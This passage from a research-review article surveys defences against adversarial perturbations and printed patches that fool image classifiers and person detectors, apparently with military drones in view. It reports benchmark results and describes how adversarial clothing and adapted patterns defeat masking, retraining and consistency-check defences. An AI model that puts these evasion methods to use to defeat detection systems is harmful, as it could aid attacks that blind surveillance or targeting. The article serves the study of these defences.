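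For this reason, Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. The drone's makers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and then the army would change the paint. The Brave1 spokesman said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that his side keeps adapting, but gave no details.

### Cleaning the picture first

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed what they describe as the first defence dedicated to these perturbations. A perturbation rectifying network processes each picture before the classifier does. They built it as follows:

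1. Compute a set of universal perturbations with the 2017 algorithm. Because that algorithm is too slow to produce more than about a hundred, combine them at random into additional synthetic ones.
2. Place the new network in front of the frozen classifier. Train it on clean and altered pictures until the classifier gives each altered picture the label it gave the clean one.
3. Train a second model to recognise a perturbation from the difference between the network's input and output.
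4. In use, classify the cleaned picture if the second model finds a perturbation, and the original picture if it doesn't.

The classifier needs no retraining. Akhtar and colleagues report success rates of up to 97.5% on new pictures with new perturbations. However, *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested the defence network on perturbations from a different method and found very poor protection, apparently because the network had learned the traits of one algorithm's output. Several simple input transformations did better.

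The defence also depends on keeping the rectifying network secret, because an attacker who has it can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect their second model to catch the stronger perturbations such an attack would produce.

### Training on shared perturbations

Shafahi and colleagues change the classifier instead. Their universal adversarial training sets the model's weights w against a single perturbation δ:

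minimise over w the maximum over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020) describes the training procedure. For each batch of pictures, the program takes one step that changes the model's weights w to lower the loss and one that changes the perturbation δ to raise it. It keeps δ between batches, so the perturbation grows stronger as the model does. A variant that needs less computation updates w and δ at the same time.

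Reusing δ saves computation. Ordinary adversarial training makes new noise for every picture, and ten-step noise takes about ten extra gradient computations per batch. In the faster variant, a single computation can supply the gradients for both w and δ, so the defence should take little more computation than normal training.

Training on per-image noise also protects against shared perturbations, since a shared perturbation is a special case of noise within the same size limit. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) finds this protection surprisingly effective, but says the training reduces accuracy on clean pictures more than necessary. Its method trains on perturbations shared by several pictures and reaches high robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy.

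None of this training covers changes larger than its perturbation budget, and printed patterns have no such limit. Training a detector on patches also takes a lot of computation. *IPG* (2025) points out that a patch can appear in so many positions, depending on where the objects are, that making a new one at every training step is impractical. It proposes a way to generate training patches with less computation, but describes comprehensive defence against patches as still out of reach. *PBCAT* (2025) also tries to extend adversarial training to physical attacks on detectors.

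### Finding the patch and masking it

Other defences are designed to locate a patch and remove it before detection. LGS smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi finds regions with pixel values that are unusually hard to predict and fills them in. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to recognise patches. PAD combines a general segmentation model with a search for regions that don't fit the rest of the picture, and NutNet uses a generative model to find regions unlike those in clean pictures.

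Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared these and other defences on 94,000 pictures with 94 kinds of patch. The table gives average precision for people, first averaged over 11 detectors and then for the worst combination of attack and detector:

| Defence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
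| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |

Defences that do well on average differ greatly in speed. PAD needs about 30 seconds per picture, so one second of video at 25 frames per second would take more than 12 minutes. NutNet is among the fastest. In a physical test with 30 printed patches, PAD did worse than several other defences because it sometimes mistook people for patches and masked them.

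Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches from image generators are especially hard to defend against, because the defence NAPGuard raised average precision by only 7.8 points for patches made by searching a frozen image generator, but by 42.6 points for a conventional attack called T-SEA. Without a defence, however, the natural-looking patches did much less damage, leaving average precision at 73.5, compared with 36.6 for T-SEA. With NAPGuard, the figures were 81.3 and 79.2, so the detector still did slightly better against the natural-looking patches.

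The masks give some support for the conclusion. NAPGuard's masks overlapped with the true patch area by 77% for T-SEA but only 11% for the natural-looking patches. NutNet's overlapped more for the natural-looking patches (39%) than for T-SEA (18%).

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for patches up to a stated number and size. Clothing that covers most of the body would exceed that size. With a single T-SEA patch on each picture, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 69.2 when protected by the certified defence ObjectSeeker, compared with 87.4 when protected by NutNet.

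*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to regenerate the picture, replacing adversarial content with ordinary content, so it doesn't need to find the patch first. A second step corrects the result. The paper reports better overall protection than earlier methods and strong resistance to attackers who know the defence. The clothing test described below did not include this method.

### Retraining on known patterns

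Zheng and colleagues also retrained SAC, NAPGuard and a third patch detector, Adyolo, on their collection. Average precision rose by a mean of 15.1 points across seven attacks. The mean gain was 9.6 points for the five attacks that contributed patches to the training data and 28.7 for the two that did not, those of Wu and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues.

The larger gain came from a much lower starting point. With Wu and colleagues' patch, retraining raised SAC from 4.2 to 71.3, but Adyolo only from 18.3 to 22.4. Retraining can therefore help a defence against patterns it has never seen, though not reliably. This is the best evidence in the defender's favour when attackers can repaint trucks or issue new editions of a shirt, but nobody had designed these patches to beat the retrained defences.

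### How attackers adapt

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested attacks that take the defence into account. They made several shirts and pairs of trousers with patterns optimised on different versions of Faster R-CNN. Two people turned in a circle in front of a camera. The researchers counted an attack as successful in any frame where the detector found no well-fitting person box with a confidence above 0.5.

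One set of clothes targeted the undefended detector and another targeted an adversarially trained one. The third targeted those two together with a detector protected by FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong internal features. These are the attack success rates for six of the nine defences:

| Defence | Clothes for the undefended detector | Clothes for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes for all three |
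|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| LGS | 28% | 79% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| FNC | 95% | 47% | 98% |
| SAC | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 68% | 96% |

Adversarial training gave strong protection until the attacker included the trained detector in the optimisation. The detector's resistance to the first set of clothes is surprising, because it had been trained only on faint noise with a budget of 4. Adapting the clothes to two defences also weakened others. LGS helped against the first set, but the third set defeated it in 83% of frames, although the attacker had not optimised against LGS.

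Attacks succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against no defence, so the two apparently never masked enough of the clothes to affect the results. NAPGuard had done well against the smaller patches in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Patch size also mattered in a separate digital test by Zhang and colleagues, where FNC protected the detector from patches of the usual size but lost its advantage when the sides of an adapted patch were 1.5 times as long.

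Some defences made the attack more successful. With the second set of clothes, adding Jedi raised the success rate from 68% to 84%. Defences can also make it harder to detect people in ordinary clothing with busy patterns. In digital tests with a random texture, SAC lowered the detector's average precision from 88.5 to 48.5.

Digital tests did not reliably predict which defences would work on video. With the first texture, LGS left average precision at 0.9 in the digital pictures, which suggests no protection, yet it stopped most of the attack in the physical test. Against the third texture, Jedi was the best of the nine defences in the digital pictures but ranked fifth on video.

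The paper's claim that one set of clothes "broke" nine defences also depends on counting single frames. The adversarially trained detector still found the wearer in 35% of frames, which might be enough for a tracker. Most defences did best when the wearer stood sideways to the camera. The rates appear to come from only 128 frames, and Zhang and colleagues report no physical results for plain or randomly patterned clothes. Without these, it is impossible to tell how many of the misses at longer distances the pattern caused, especially since the adversarially trained detector has trouble with small objects anyway.

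Attackers can also adapt to defences that check consistency. PercepGuard raises an alarm when the shape and movement of a tracked box don't fit a pedestrian. It caught the original FlyTrap patterns in 60.7% of digital tests, but only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues added the shape of the box to the optimisation. VOGUES, which also checks the person's pose, raised an alarm for 88.8% of the original patterns and 52.4% of the adapted ones. An ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, so a drone using VOGUES would often reject harmless scenes. Across four trackers, adapting to these defences lowered the attack's score by at most 10.2 points, and in three of the eight cases the score rose.

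In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PAD remained fairly robust to adapted patches, while SAC was easy to bypass. They suggest PAD resisted because useful gradients are difficult to compute through its large segmentation model. This difficulty may only slow an attacker, who could use a search method that needs no gradients.

The attacker's other option is to produce new patterns faster than the defender can train against them. One trained generator can produce a family of perturbations, and Swearingen says his program makes new patterns every minute. But defenders can use the same generators to produce training data, and a new digital pattern still has to be printed and put on a car. Hayes and Danezis's repeated rounds of attack and retraining favoured the attacker, but they used digital noise against a classifier, so new patterns didn't have to be printed or attached to anything.

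### Why per-image noise is harder to learn and to place

Per-image noise gives the defender no fixed pattern to photograph and add to a training set. The model has to learn to resist a range of small changes, so ordinary adversarial training makes new noise for each picture. Patch detectors don't help, because the noise is spread thinly over the image. Noise from a picture-dependent generator is an intermediate case, since its outputs often share a texture that a defender could learn.

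On a physical object, the advantage reverses. Park and colleagues found that per-image noise fails once it shifts by a few pixels. A walking person moves further than that between frames, so a printed copy would stop working almost immediately. An attacker with access to the system can avoid this problem by altering the video after it is recorded, computing new noise for each frame.

A screen or projector could change the pattern as the scene changes. Xie and colleagues note that earlier attacks on trackers used both, but that screens are awkward to carry and projectors need a nearby flat surface and suitable light. For someone walking outdoors, a fixed print is still more practical, even though a defender can learn to recognise it.
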